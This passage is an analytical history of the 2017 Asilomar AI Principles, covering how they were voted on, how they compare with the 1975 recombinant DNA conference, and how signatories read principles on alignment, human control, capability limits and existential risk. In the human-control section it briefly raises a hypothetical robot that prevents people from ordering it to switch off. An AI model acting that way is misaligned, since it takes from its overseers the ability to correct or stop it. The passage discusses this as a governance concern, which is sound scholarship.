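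Some principles got more than 97% support. According to Tegmark, this consensus "allowed us to set a high bar", and FLI kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of the attendees agreed on. The organisers passed a sign-up sheet around the auditorium, then put the text online for anyone to sign. More than 1,500 people had signed by 31 January, according to CSER (2017), whose researchers and advisers had helped to develop the principles. Gizmodo Australia soon reported nearly 2,300 signatories, including 880 researchers in AI and robotics.

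Tegmark's account of the drafting is the fullest, and he was writing it on the flight home. FLI's own account is a less reliable record of the time. It is dated 18 January 2017, but in it FLI says the principles have "since become one of the most influential sets of governance principles", so FLI must have rewritten at least part of it later. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes two paragraphs of the original version that are no longer there. In one of them, the organisers hoped that the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion" and "aspirational goals", which is more modest than the later claim of influence.

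Tegmark describes a rejected principle against making strong assumptions about whether advanced AI would have, or need, consciousness or feelings. The drafters reworded it many times and finally replaced "consciousness" with "subjective experience", but it got only 88% support. It committed people only to keeping an open mind, so vague wording was not enough to get a principle adopted.

### What the 90% measures

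Neither FLI nor Tegmark gives the survey's exact question, the number of people who answered or the result for each principle. FLI's account refers to 90% of "the conference participants", but surveys usually count only the people who reply. If all 157 people on FLI's list replied, a principle needed 142 supporters, but if only 100 replied, it needed 90, or 57% of the list. It is also unclear whether the nine local organisers, who were all on the list, took part in the survey.

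The percentage covers only people FLI had invited. Alexander noted that they were mostly Americans and Europeans, and that they realised during the conference that they had few contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia. A principle about avoiding an arms race could therefore get 90% support without input from most AI researchers in those two countries.

The high threshold also gave small groups a veto, since any 16 of the 157 voters could block a principle. More than 20 of the guests worked for Google, DeepMind, OpenAI, IBM, Facebook, Apple, Baidu or Microsoft. There is no sign that they voted together, but a principle that all of them disliked could not have passed. Neither could one that offended the critics of superintelligence or the people most worried about it.

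The easiest way to avoid a veto is to leave out the details. Suppose the organisers ask 100 people about two versions of a principle on testing:

- **Vague:** "Developers should test AI systems adequately before releasing them."
- **Specific:** "Developers should not release an AI system until an outside laboratory has tested it for three months."

Three people reject the vague version because they think existing law is enough, and the other 97 accept it. The specific version has 66 supporters. The same three people reject it, along with 14 who don't want outsiders to examine a company's systems, 11 who think three months is too long, and 6 who think it is much too short.

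The specific version gets 66 of the 100 votes, 24 short of the 90% threshold. The vague version goes on the list with 97% support, which includes 17 people who want outside testing and disagree only about the three months. Someone who read only the final list would not learn about this disagreement, or that 83 of the 100 people wanted outside testing.

A principle can fail even if few people object to each detail. If 97 of 100 attendees support a principle and each added detail loses three different people, it has 91 supporters after two details and fails with 88 after three.

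The 90% rule also doesn't guarantee that anyone accepts the whole list. If 10 people in 100 can reject each of the 23 principles, all 23 could pass with 230 rejections in total, enough for every person to reject two. Tegmark wrote that in practice most participants felt comfortable endorsing all of them. This is believable, but the evidence for it is the sign-up sheet rather than the 90% rule.

FLI also seems to have chosen the threshold after seeing the results. At 85%, the principle about consciousness would have passed, and at 95% the list might have been much shorter. Organisers who know the scores can set the threshold to keep the principles they like, but Tegmark evidently didn't, because he counted the excluded consciousness principle among his "personal favorites".

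There is still a good case for a high threshold. A two-thirds threshold might have allowed sharper demands, but a third of the guests could have refused to sign some of them, and FLI wanted signatures from people who disagreed about a great deal. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene, who took part, said in *Joshua Greene Interview* (Conn, 2017) that the principles had to be general enough for people to agree on, but not so general that they were "just completely empty". Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, was happy to leave the meaning of "beneficial" open and told Gizmodo Australia, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways". Lin was less comfortable with this because it is rare to benefit everybody, so someone has to decide whose interests to sacrifice.

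Greene also thought it was useful to agree early. He borrowed the philosopher John Rawls's idea of a "veil of ignorance", on which fair rules are those that people would choose without knowing their own place in society. In 2017, nobody knew which company or country would build the most powerful AI, so people could comfortably say that it should benefit everyone. Whoever built it might feel differently afterwards, so there was a reason to write down even a broad principle before anyone had a strong interest in breaking it. But some guests had a better idea of their prospects than others. The heads of DeepMind and OpenAI didn't know that they would build the most powerful AI, but they must have thought it more likely than did guests from groups that weren't developing AI, such as the American Civil Liberties Union.

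### "Generic platitudes" and common knowledge

Alexander was grateful for his invitation but thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes". He compared the lunchtime discussion to a sensory deprivation tank, in which people who have too little to look at start to hallucinate. Some guests rolled their eyes and others became emotionally involved. A philosophy professor led Alexander's table through calm and reasonable arguments. Alexander's girlfriend said other tables did "everything short of come to blows".

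Other participants' accounts partly support Alexander. Selman recalled that people reacted to most of the principles with "well of course this sounds good". Tegmark admitted that some sounded about as controversial as a statement in favour of peace, love and motherhood, though he thought many others had "real teeth". The quarrels don't necessarily show that the principles were more substantial than Alexander allowed, because people also fight over what a platitude commits them to, and the final text didn't settle what the principles required.

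He was much more impressed by the conference itself, which he called a "coming-out party" for AI safety research. One especially well-received talk urged researchers to end the taboo around the subject. The speaker described a postdoctoral researcher who had hidden his work on it from his professor, who was also working on it in secret.

Alexander thought the programme helped because superintelligence was, as in San Juan, only one of several subjects. Researchers could tell their friends they were going for the talks on unemployment and had only happened to be nearby when Musk talked about superintelligence. Once there, they heard prestigious people call for an end to the taboo and saw the audience applaud. Alexander concluded that the conference had created common knowledge that everyone saw value in research on aligning AI's goals, though this was "not entirely constrained by whether any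 such agreement actually existed".

A fact is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is more than everyone knowing it privately. If the professor had come across the postdoc's notes by accident and kept quiet, he would have known that they shared an interest, but the postdoc would have gone on hiding his work. Their behavior changes only when both know about the shared interest and each can see that the other knows. Public applause makes a shared interest common knowledge for a whole room at once.

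Public agreement can matter even if it is weak. Imagine 100 researchers, 40 of whom would like to work on AI safety but will do so openly only if they expect most of their colleagues to accept it. At first, each of the 40 assumes that hardly anyone would. Then all 100 hear a famous professor praise the subject, and nearly everyone claps. Some clap out of politeness, but the 40 can't tell who, so they decide it is safe to begin, and the field gains 40 people without anyone changing their mind about AI.

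If the agreement was partly an illusion, the conference created a common *belief* rather than common knowledge, because people can't know something that is false. Such a belief is fragile, because one respected colleague who publicly calls the subject silly may end it. Etzioni did something like this the following year when he called worry about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument". But by then many researchers had grants, papers and students in the field, and no longer needed everyone's approval.

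Participants at Asilomar agreed only in general terms that safety is important, which was much more useful for recruiting researchers than for restraining companies. A researcher who wants to study AI safety only needs to know that colleagues won't ridicule the work. But before a company delays a product to make it safer, it needs to know that its competitors will delay theirs too, and for that they would all need to know what "safe" requires.

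### The borrowed name

To scientists, "Asilomar" usually means the February 1975 conference where molecular biologists met to decide how to handle recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Katja Grace of MIRI, who attended both of FLI's conferences, had studied the 1975 conference as a possible model for work on AI risk. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) describes how it came about.

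In 1972, Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the result into living bacteria, but decided not to after another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected. The following year, other researchers made such combinations much easier to produce. In July 1974, a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until a conference could assess the danger, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

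The conference ended the moratorium and set conditions for resuming the research. It sorted experiments into four groups, each with its own safety precautions, and named some that nobody should do yet. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, made the resulting guidelines a condition of its funding.

| | Asilomar 1975 | Asilomar 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Experiments that biologists were ready to do | AI from current systems to superintelligence |
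| Before the meeting | A voluntary halt to some experiments | No halt |
| Weapons and social effects | Off the agenda | On the agenda |
| Voting | The organisers tried to avoid a vote, but participants insisted | The organisers surveyed everyone and required 90% |
| Result | Graded laboratory precautions and a list of experiments to postpone | 23 principles |
| Enforcement | A condition of NIH funding | None |

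The 2017 meeting and Berg's earlier Asilomar conference both reflected the idea that scientists should discuss the dangers of their own work before others force them to. Berg's organisers feared that a conference only about risks would bore the scientists, so they included a good deal of science. FLI similarly included other subjects alongside superintelligence.

FLI's voting method was arguably more democratic than that of the 1975 organisers, who didn't expect consensus and so planned to present the recommendations as their own statement. Participants demanded a vote and overwhelmingly supported the document, but three of the most eminent, including James Watson, voted against it. The organisers then edited the text further, which annoyed some of the people who had approved it.

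FLI did not copy the biologists' specific rules. The biologists had a strong reason to be specific, because their experiments were on hold until they agreed on terms. A law professor had also just explained what might happen to them if their research hurt someone, and Grace reports that the talk frightened them into producing recommendations the next day. Nobody's work was on hold in January 2017, so the AI researchers lost nothing by leaving the details open.

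Their task was also harder than the biologists' in 1975. The biologists worried about dangers that might arise within months, and Grace found little sign that they considered any more than fifteen years away. In 2017 nobody could specify equipment to contain a superintelligence the way a scientist can specify which laboratory should handle a particular bacterium. Berg and another organiser, David Baltimore, thought the 1975 conference had succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions. FLI's list, by contrast, covered privacy, weapons and the distribution of wealth. Martin Rees, who spoke at Asilomar in 2017, had suggested to Grace that voluntary agreement was easier in 1975 because the field was small and had less commercial pressure.

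Another advantage of specific rules is that people can find out when the rules are wrong. The NIH relaxed its guidelines on recombinant DNA as evidence came in that it was fairly safe. It is hard to imagine evidence that would lead anyone to relax a principle in favour of beneficial AI.

The 1975 conference is a disputed model. At a fiftieth-anniversary meeting, the historian Luis Campos described three rival ways of remembering it: as a model of responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of research, and as an elitist gathering that shut other people out (*A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Rice Magazine). J. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies science and democracy, is closest to the third. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that the conference's real legacy is the practice of scientists regulating themselves. Hurlbut thinks this practice may win "public acquiescence" and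 protect scientists' freedom for a while, but that in the long run it has produced "reactive distrust".

*Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (Making Science Public, 2026) offers a more favourable reading, treating the biologists' acceptance of responsibility as "a speech act carried out in front of witnesses". On this view, saying they were responsible was part of becoming responsible. The AI researchers who signed a sheet in a crowded auditorium did something similar. But the biologists had already given up experiments they wanted to do, which made their declaration easier to believe. Journalists also attended the biologists' meeting, which Berg thought had protected it from looking like "a secretive meeting of scientists". FLI published videos of most of its talks but discouraged guests from reporting who said what.

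Hurlbut's criticism only partly applies to FLI's conference. The guests came from many more professions than in 1975, and some worked for organisations that exist to defend the public against companies and governments. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that researchers alone shouldn't decide how science moves forward, and by that standard FLI did better than Berg. But FLI still chose who could vote, and everyone else saw the principles only after they were finished and could then choose whether to sign them.

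## What the principles say about future AI

The finished list has a short introduction and three headings. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has this structure:

| Heading | Principles | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Research Issues | 1–5 | The goal and funding of research, links with policymakers, cooperation among developers |
| Ethics and Values | 6–18 | Safety, explanations of harm and of court decisions, human values and control, privacy, shared wealth, weapons |
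| Longer-term Issues | 19–23 | The limits of AI, its importance, its risks, self-improvement, superintelligence |

FLI put long-term risk at the end of the list, as the 2015 priorities document had done. The first 18 principles don't mention existential risk or superintelligence. But Principles 10 and 16, on value alignment and human control, deal with the main problems in Bostrom's book. FLI placed them in the middle group, near principles on privacy and the courts, and worded them so that they would also apply to a self-driving car.

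Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, describe the list as a way of promoting longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, and as a distraction from harm that AI already does. That is hard to reconcile with the table, since most of the principles apply to systems that existed in 2017 and only one names existential risk. They have a stronger case when they object that the drafters never settled what counts as a risk or a benefit, and for whom.

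FLI's Ariel Conn interviewed signatories about individual principles and published their views on the wording. The interviews are an unusually good record of what people believed they were signing.

### Value Alignment: whose values?

Principle 10 says that designers should build "highly autonomous" AI systems so that their goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values" for as long as they run. Some signatories wanted to change this wording. In *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?* (Conn, 2017), Yoshua Bengio called "assured" too strong, because perfect alignment might be impossible, and preferred something like "we'll do our best". Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, wanted to delete "highly", because even a slightly autonomous system should respect human values. Bengio's edit would have changed the principle a good deal, because a company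 whose system had hurt people could truthfully say that it had done its best.

Neither objected to "human values", which is the hardest part. Francesca Rossi, by then at IBM, called this principle the one "closest to my heart" in *Francesca Rossi Interview* (Conn, 2017). She wanted it to cover systems that advise people as well as autonomous ones, and said the person working with such a system should be sure it has "values aligned to that person". People would need to write down the relevant values for every job and task.

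One of Rossi's examples was a machine that works with doctors. Suppose it recommends treatments for a man with advanced cancer. The doctor wants him to live as long as possible, the man would rather have four months at home than eight on a ward, and the hospital needs the bed. Under Rossi's wording, the machine should probably side with the doctor. But all three sides have human values, so the machine would satisfy Principle 10 whichever one it served.

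Anca Dragan, who works on robots at Berkeley, doubted that people could write down their values. In *Anca Dragan Interview* (Conn, 2017), she said that even AI experts are bad at specifying what a system should aim for. She wanted systems to be uncertain about their objectives and to treat what people say and do as evidence of what those objectives should be.

For example, a cleaning robot finds papers spread over a desk. It starts with a 70% chance that the owner wants them in a pile and a 30% chance that the owner laid them out on purpose. The robot makes a pile, and the owner spreads the papers out again. Suppose an owner would do that 80% of the time if the layout was deliberate and 5% of the time if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the layout was deliberate is now

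(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 87%,

so the robot leaves the desk alone. Nobody had to write a rule about papers.

This works for one owner. If a second person shares the desk and prefers piles, the robot won't know whose wishes should count, even if it watches them both for years and learns exactly what each wants. Dragan said people need to tell robots to optimise for "the world we actually want", but as in the 2015 letter, it is unclear who "we" are.

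In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) separated the technical question of how to put values into a machine from the normative question of which values to put in. Dragan and Rossi disagreed mainly about the technical question. Principle 10 leaves both questions open. Gabriel also distinguished minimalist alignment, which ties AI to some plausible set of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from a more ambitious maximalist kind, and a signatory could have had either in mind.

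Other signatories did raise the normative question. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, pointed out that people don't agree on common values and that even the values they share change. The philosopher Patrick Lin said in his interview with Conn that aligning AI with whatever values someone specifies isn't enough, because some people's values are bad. FLI still treated the matter as unsettled in December 2017, when the programme of one of its workshops included the question of who should have "decision rights" when values conflict (Future of Life Institute, 2017).

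Signatories also disagreed about why Principle 10 mattered. Rossi thought value alignment needed solving "right now", and not because anyone expected a superintelligence. Yampolskiy said in *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (Conn, 2017) that he expected people to "lose all control" of superintelligent systems when they appeared. If he is right, nobody can ever give the assurance that the principle calls for, and it amounts to a ban on building such systems, though Rossi evidently didn't think she was signing one.

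A sharper version might have read: "Nobody should release a highly autonomous system until outside experts have tested what it aims at, and until its developer has published whose values it will follow when people disagree." Dragan gave a reason to be wary of such precision. She said some of the principles "seemed great on the surface", but she worried about turning them into policies, because writing a law is like writing an objective for a robot. Lawmakers can't imagine every situation, so a law can fail just as the instruction to the vacuum cleaner did. A developer might meet the testing requirement by choosing outside experts who never find anything wrong. But the vague version is also flawed, because nobody can tell whether a developer has broken it.

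### Human Control: can people change their minds?

Under Principle 16, humans should "choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" and should also choose the objectives. The psychologist Joshua Greene said in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) that "it's not clear what it would mean to violate that rule", because people build every AI system and so have in some sense delegated every decision it makes. For example, the person in charge of a walking robot doesn't choose where each foot lands, but has decided to let the robot choose.

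Greene thought the difficulty would grow as systems became more flexible. An employer who tells someone to solve a problem doesn't add that they mustn't murder anybody or spend all the company's money on it, because the employee already knows. If a machine can act as freely as an employee but doesn't share those assumptions, Greene asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?"

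The word "choose" in Principle 16 is compatible with both the view that people must always be able to overrule the machine and the opposing view that they may hand over everything, as long as they do so deliberately. A town council could vote to let an AI system run the town's finances permanently, with no way to cancel the arrangement. This would comply with the principle, because humans would have chosen the objective and whether and how to delegate. But if a new council wanted the finances back two years later, it couldn't get them. Principle 16 covers handing decisions over but not taking them back, a problem that has its own heading in the 2015 priorities document.

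Even a rule about taking decisions back might not be enough. When Dragan discussed Principle 6, on safety, she imagined a robot whose designers require it to turn off whenever someone tells it to. A sufficiently intelligent robot might find ways to stop people from giving the order.

Yampolskiy thought that people had "already surrendered control" in many areas. By his figures, AI systems made over 85% of all stock trades, and people were too slow to step in. He thought people accepted this as long as the machines made the decisions people would make with enough intelligence and time. Lin also didn't think people needed meaningful control over everything, but without it, people might not know whom to blame for an accident.

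Putting a human in charge of every decision would therefore have been the wrong way to make the principle more specific. John Havens, who directed the engineers' association IEEE's work on AI ethics, wanted humans to stay involved until systems had proved themselves. But he called it "the most dangerous situation" when someone has to watch a system that works 99% of the time, because people stop paying attention. A better version would have read, "People must be able to take back any decision that they hand to an AI system, and must never hand over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Some governments might have objected to that last clause, since Yampolskiy listed nuclear retaliation among the things that machines already controlled "in some cases".

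### Capability Caution: Weld and Yampolskiy

Principle 19 is the most modest of the principles about future AI. Because there was "no consensus", the signatories agreed to "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". This wording is one-sided because it doesn't cover strong assumptions about rapid progress, such as a 2017 prediction that AI would certainly outdo everyone at everything by 2025. Bart Selman, by contrast, told Conn that it would be wrong to assume either that AI will reach superhuman ability or that some limit will stop it.

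Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and explained his doubts in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*. He said "I agree!" about Principle 19 because, as a scientist, he opposed unjustified assumptions about anything. But the principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that AI would very soon become superhumanly intelligent in general. A number of people at the workshop believed this, but he considered it a distraction. He worried much more about unemployment than about Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and more about a terrorist who programs an AI system to kill than about a system that decides to kill on its own.

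Yampolskiy agreed with the same sentence for nearly the opposite reason. He said that people in cryptography plan for the worst case by default, and that people should do the same with AI by assuming it "will become maximally capable" and preparing for that. "If we are wrong," he said, "we will still be in great shape." This is a strong assumption about future AI, though Principle 19 doesn't rule it out. Conn's *How Smart Can AI Get?* (2017) similarly explains the principle as the view that "it's safer to assume that there are no upper limits", although the people at Asilomar had only agreed not to assume that there was one.

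Weld and Yampolskiy differ over how much is lost by preparing for the worst if it never happens. In cryptography, such preparation usually means a longer key and a little more computing time. Weld thought that preparing for superintelligence took attention away from problems that would arrive sooner. If he was right and superintelligence never came, people would have wasted years they could have used to work on unemployment, and would be worse off. Yampolskiy would answer that no such waste compares with extinction, but Principle 19 doesn't mention extinction, or what anyone should do if AI's capabilities have no upper limit.

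Guruduth Banavar, a vice president of IBM Research, signed for another reason. He saw the principle as an argument for more ambitious AI, because he didn't want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be".

Weld and Yampolskiy would have disagreed about a version of the principle that included a number, such as "Governments should plan on at least a one-in-ten chance that AI will outperform people at most kinds of work by 2037." Weld would probably have refused to endorse it, and Yampolskiy might have thought one in ten much too low.

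Two official reports had made bolder assumptions a few months earlier, and FLI's team read both before drafting the principles. In September 2016, the hundred-year study that Eric Horvitz set up at Stanford published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016). Its 17 authors included Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, two of the best-known critics of the 2014 warnings. They found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and considered it unlikely that machines would have long-term goals of their own in the near future.

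Tegmark and Russell replied in an article on the gotcha! website. Russell accepted that the threat wasn't imminent, but questioned whether the report was too rosy. Tegmark took the report to claim that superhuman robots were "probably impossible", and said some AI researchers considered that too pessimistic. If he read it correctly, the report made the kind of assumption that Principle 19 warns against.

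The White House report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), came out in October. In its covering letter, two of President Obama's science and technology advisers called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's general intelligence within 20 years. Someone could believe that and still sign Principle 19, because the forecast is about timing. The report also recommended research on AI's longer-term capabilities and how to manage them, and for that reason MIRI called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). As in the home-insurance argument of 2015, officials could support the research while thinking human-level AI a remote possibility.

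Half of those 20 years have now passed, and "very unlikely" looks far too confident. When Conn wrote about Principle 19, her examples of rapid progress were programs that played Go and Atari games, better translation, and self-driving vehicles. Weld placed AI systems that build other AI systems "maybe someday in the distant future". AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, do a growing share of their research, and have proved famous conjectures that mathematicians could not. People who followed Principle 19 in 2017 would have been less surprised than people who relied on either official report. Weld may still have been right about priorities, because a problem can arrive early without being the most urgent one.

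### Importance: a large change of some kind

According to Principle 20, advanced AI could bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth", so people should plan for it with "commensurate care and resources". An earlier White House report was much more restrained, noting that many people compared the promise of AI to advances in mobile computing. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin mocked this in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) with a quiz that asked readers to compare AI to the hookah, to mobile computing, or to the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew better and didn't want to alarm the public.

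Principle 20 is close to Hibbard's last answer, but it adds "could", and the "profound change" it describes can be good or bad. In *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (Conn, 2017), Banavar said he believed strongly in the principle. He expected people working with AI to solve big problems in health, education and the environment, and thought autonomous AI was "too far out". Yampolskiy thought the future might have no meaningful place for people. He called the design of human-level AI the most important event in human history and said "it is impossible to over-prepare for it".

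Walsh complained that the principle applied to any technology that changes society, including the steam engine, social media and fire. Weld similarly thought that many of the 23 principles would still hold if someone replaced "artificial intelligence" with "biotech or big data or pesticides", and that singling out AI therefore implied it was more worrying than other technologies.

Replacing "AI" with another technology works better for some principles than for others. "Pesticides should be safe throughout their operational lifetime" sounds sensible, but the same change to Principle 20 produces "Advanced pesticides could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth", which sounds exaggerated. The claim is doubtful even for the steam engine, which transformed human history but hardly compares with the evolution of the brain. Principle 20 therefore makes a cautious but real claim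 about AI.

The part about "care and resources" has less content because it gives no figure, so anyone can regard their current spending as commensurate. FLI could have proposed, for example, that developers spend a fifth of their research budgets on safety. A company would then know whether it had complied, and Banavar and Yampolskiy could have argued about whether a fifth was too much or too little.

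### Risks: a millionfold difference

Principle 21, the only one that names existential risk, requires that the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", receive "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". It doesn't specify who must make these efforts.

In ordinary speech, an expected impact is one that people think will happen. In decision theory, it is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. With 8 billion lives at stake, someone who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 1 in 10 million expects

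8,000,000,000 × 0.0000001 = 800 deaths,

and someone who puts it at 10% expects

8,000,000,000 × 0.1 = 800,000,000 deaths.

Principle 21 requires efforts to plan for and mitigate AI risks to be "commensurate with their expected impact," but it gives no estimate of how likely those risks are. Two people whose estimates of the chance of extinction from AI differ by a factor of a million can therefore both sincerely sign it. One would put roughly as much effort into preventing extinction as into preventing a few bad plane crashes, and the other as much as into preventing the worst disaster in history. Someone who thinks the chance is zero can also sign, and the principle would not require them to do anything about extinction.

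Weld, one of the signatories, asked, "How could I disagree?" but was uneasy because the wording suggested that AI had a significant chance of posing an existential risk. He worried more about catastrophes short of extinction, and thought the immediate danger depended less on a system's intelligence than on what it has the power to do. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes through an automated system far less intelligent than AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players but, in Weld's words, "can't hurt anyone".

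In *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017), Selman said he was "quite certain it's not zero". He thought that part of the research community should take the risk seriously even if superintelligence was far off and might never come. In 2015, by contrast, he had played down the danger to reporters.

Lin objected to the word "commensurate", asking whether it referred to the probability of a risk, the amount of damage or the two multiplied together. The choice affects which risks take priority. A costly failure of trading software is far more probable than extinction, so it comes first if people rank risks by probability, but extinction comes first if they rank them by damage. If they multiply the two, the ranking depends on a probability that nobody knows.

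He also feared that with a large enough disaster the numbers would "break the math", so that a tiny probability could justify anything. Lin's own example was a chance of 0.000001%, or 1 in 100 million. With 8 billion lives at stake this gives only 80 expected deaths, which breaks nothing. The trouble starts when people also count future generations, as those who worry about existential risk usually do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives:

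| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among 8 billion people alive now | Expected number of future lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 800 million | 100 billion |

Two signatories who assigned the same probability could therefore still differ more than a hundredfold on the expected impact if only one of them counted people who don't exist yet. The drafters also left open whether to count those people.

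The principle looks stranger when lives are given a dollar value. Suppose a government will spend up to $10 million to save one life. If the expected number of deaths is 800, it should be willing to pay $8 billion to remove the danger, more than a thousand times what FLI's grant winners shared in 2015. Even a signatory who thought the risk absurdly small would then have to support a large increase in spending. If the expected number is 800 million, the sum is $8 quadrillion, many times what the world produces in a year.

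Nate Soares, who by then ran MIRI, criticised Principle 21 mainly for tying the attention a risk gets to the size of the risk rather than to how useful the attention would be. For example, if one danger has an expected toll of 800 million lives, and an extra $1 million of research would reduce it by one part in a billion, the money would save 0.8 expected lives. If another danger has an expected toll of 80,000, and the same money would reduce it by one part in a thousand, it would save 80. The principle as written favours work on the first danger, even though the extra money would save more lives if spent on the second, as Soares's version recommends.

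Soares also thought the principle mentioned existential risk without giving the idea any content. He proposed a replacement with "more teeth". He wrote that machines able to learn and plan at least as well as people across many real-world domains would pose "enormous global accident risks" if mishandled. He therefore called for extraordinary care in developing them, and for researchers to build enough trust among themselves that nobody felt pressured to cut corners on safety.

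"Extraordinary care" in Soares's version is no easier to measure than "commensurate", but his version makes a claim that someone could reject. Weld already disliked the suggestion that existential risk was significant. Because a principle needed 90% support, a small minority who shared his doubts could have kept Soares's version off the list.

### What Hibbard found missing

Hibbard had attended the San Juan conference, but FLI didn't invite him to Asilomar. On 1 February 2017 he published *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, explaining why he would not sign them. He agreed with Principles 19 and 20 about how far AI could transform life, and thought this was why the public needed to know what advanced systems were for and how they worked.

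Under Principle 7, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, and under Principle 8, AI systems involved in court decisions should provide an explanation that a competent person can check. Hibbard thought these two principles were much too narrow, because many effects of advanced AI would be too complex and subtle for people to notice. He imagined talking machines that become people's constant companions, with advertisers or politicians paying for them to influence their users' opinions. A woman whose companion slowly changed how she voted might never feel harmed, so she would have no reason to ask for an explanation under Principle 7. Principle 12 would let her manage and control her data, but Hibbard pointed out that this does not cover how others use it.

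Without such transparency, he wrote, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and resolve their ambiguities reasonably. The other principles are vague, and if developers decide what "human values" and "commensurate" mean, outsiders need to know what the systems are doing to judge those decisions.

Hibbard expected people to object that openness would help criminals and reduce companies' competitive advantage. He replied that criminals would gain little from published algorithms, because their systems would mainly lack data, and that governments could find secret AI systems by their heavy use of processors, networks and electricity. He also thought the stakes outweighed companies' competitive advantage. He cited Volkswagen, which had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in trade-secret software.

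His proposal doesn't distinguish what a company wants a system to do from what the system has actually learned to aim for, which is harder to disclose. A company can publish its intentions, as Volkswagen could have done, but it may not know what its system has learned. Weld told FLI that it was "notoriously difficult" to understand what deep neural networks had learned, and he wished the conference had spent more time on making machines explain themselves. Disclosing a company's intentions would have been feasible in 2017, and would have been enough to expose a companion built to sell votes.

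Weld had concerns about the wording of many principles and was "a little bit torn", but he signed because he thought the spirit was right. Hibbard agreed with much of the text but refused to sign. He wrote that signing would indicate that he accepted what it omitted.

### Bolder than the open letter

Though vague, the 2017 text went well beyond the 2015 open letter. The letter's only reference to danger was "potential pitfalls", while the Asilomar Principles explicitly include existential risk and superintelligence. Their signatories agreed that AI might change the history of life on Earth, and Principle 22 covers machines that improve themselves, the old idea behind the intelligence explosion. The letter was also mainly a request for research, whereas the principles include standards for AI systems themselves.

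Rossi, who had helped to organise the San Juan conference, doubted that anyone could have written such a list there. "We could not have done that kind of effort with the principles," she said. She explained that the discussion was not yet about these issues and things were less clear. Weld had publicly supported the milder letter of January 2015. Two years later he signed a text about existential risk, though he still didn't think people should spend very much time worrying about it.

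## What the principles ask of developers, tested on their conduct

Outsiders could test four of the Asilomar Principles against actual conduct: Race Avoidance (5), AI Arms Race (18), Recursive Self-Improvement (22) and Common Good (23). To do so, they need to know who has to act, what counts as a breach and who decides whether one has happened.

| Principle | Who must act | What would count as a breach | Who judges |
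|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Race Avoidance | "Teams developing AI systems" | Failing to cooperate "actively" against corner-cutting on unnamed "safety standards" | Not stated |
| 18. AI Arms Race | Not stated | "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons", with no account of when competition becomes a race | Not stated |
| 22. Recursive Self-Improvement | Not stated | Self-improving or self-replicating AI without "strict" measures | Not stated |
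| 23. Common Good | Not stated | Superintelligence that serves "one state or organization", or ideals that few people share | Not stated |

Only Principle 5 names who has to act. Principle 18, for example, states that an arms race "should be avoided" without naming who should avoid it.

It is also unclear whom the signatures commit. The text of the Future of Life Institute's page lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, but the page's counter shows 5,720 signatures. The institute doesn't count companies separately. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of DeepMind, signed, as did Elon Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever, its research director, but their signatures committed them personally at most. Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals, didn't exist until 2021, so its conduct shows how the industry behaves but not whether the company kept a promise.

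### Racing without cutting corners

Principle 5, titled "Race Avoidance", asks teams to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, but it doesn't require anyone to avoid a race. Formula One teams accept common rules on helmets and crash tests, then try as hard as they can to beat each other. AI companies could likewise compete as hard as they can and still comply if they kept to common safety standards, though the principles don't name any.

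The signatories' companies have competed. In March 2023, Musk and Bengio signed FLI's call for a six-month pause in AI training. Fortune (2023) reported that by July Musk had launched his own AI company, xAI, partly to prevent the extinction of mankind. A newcomer that takes safety seriously might raise everyone's standards, but it also gives its competitors another reason to hurry. Principle 5 doesn't make clear whether founding such a company is a breach.

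The companies have also cooperated. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety. In 2026 OpenAI promised to develop standards with other leading developers, "with or without government support", and to seek international agreement on when development should slow or stop. Principle 5 calls for this kind of cooperation so that developers don't cut corners on safety standards, but nine years after Asilomar, companies were still working out those standards.

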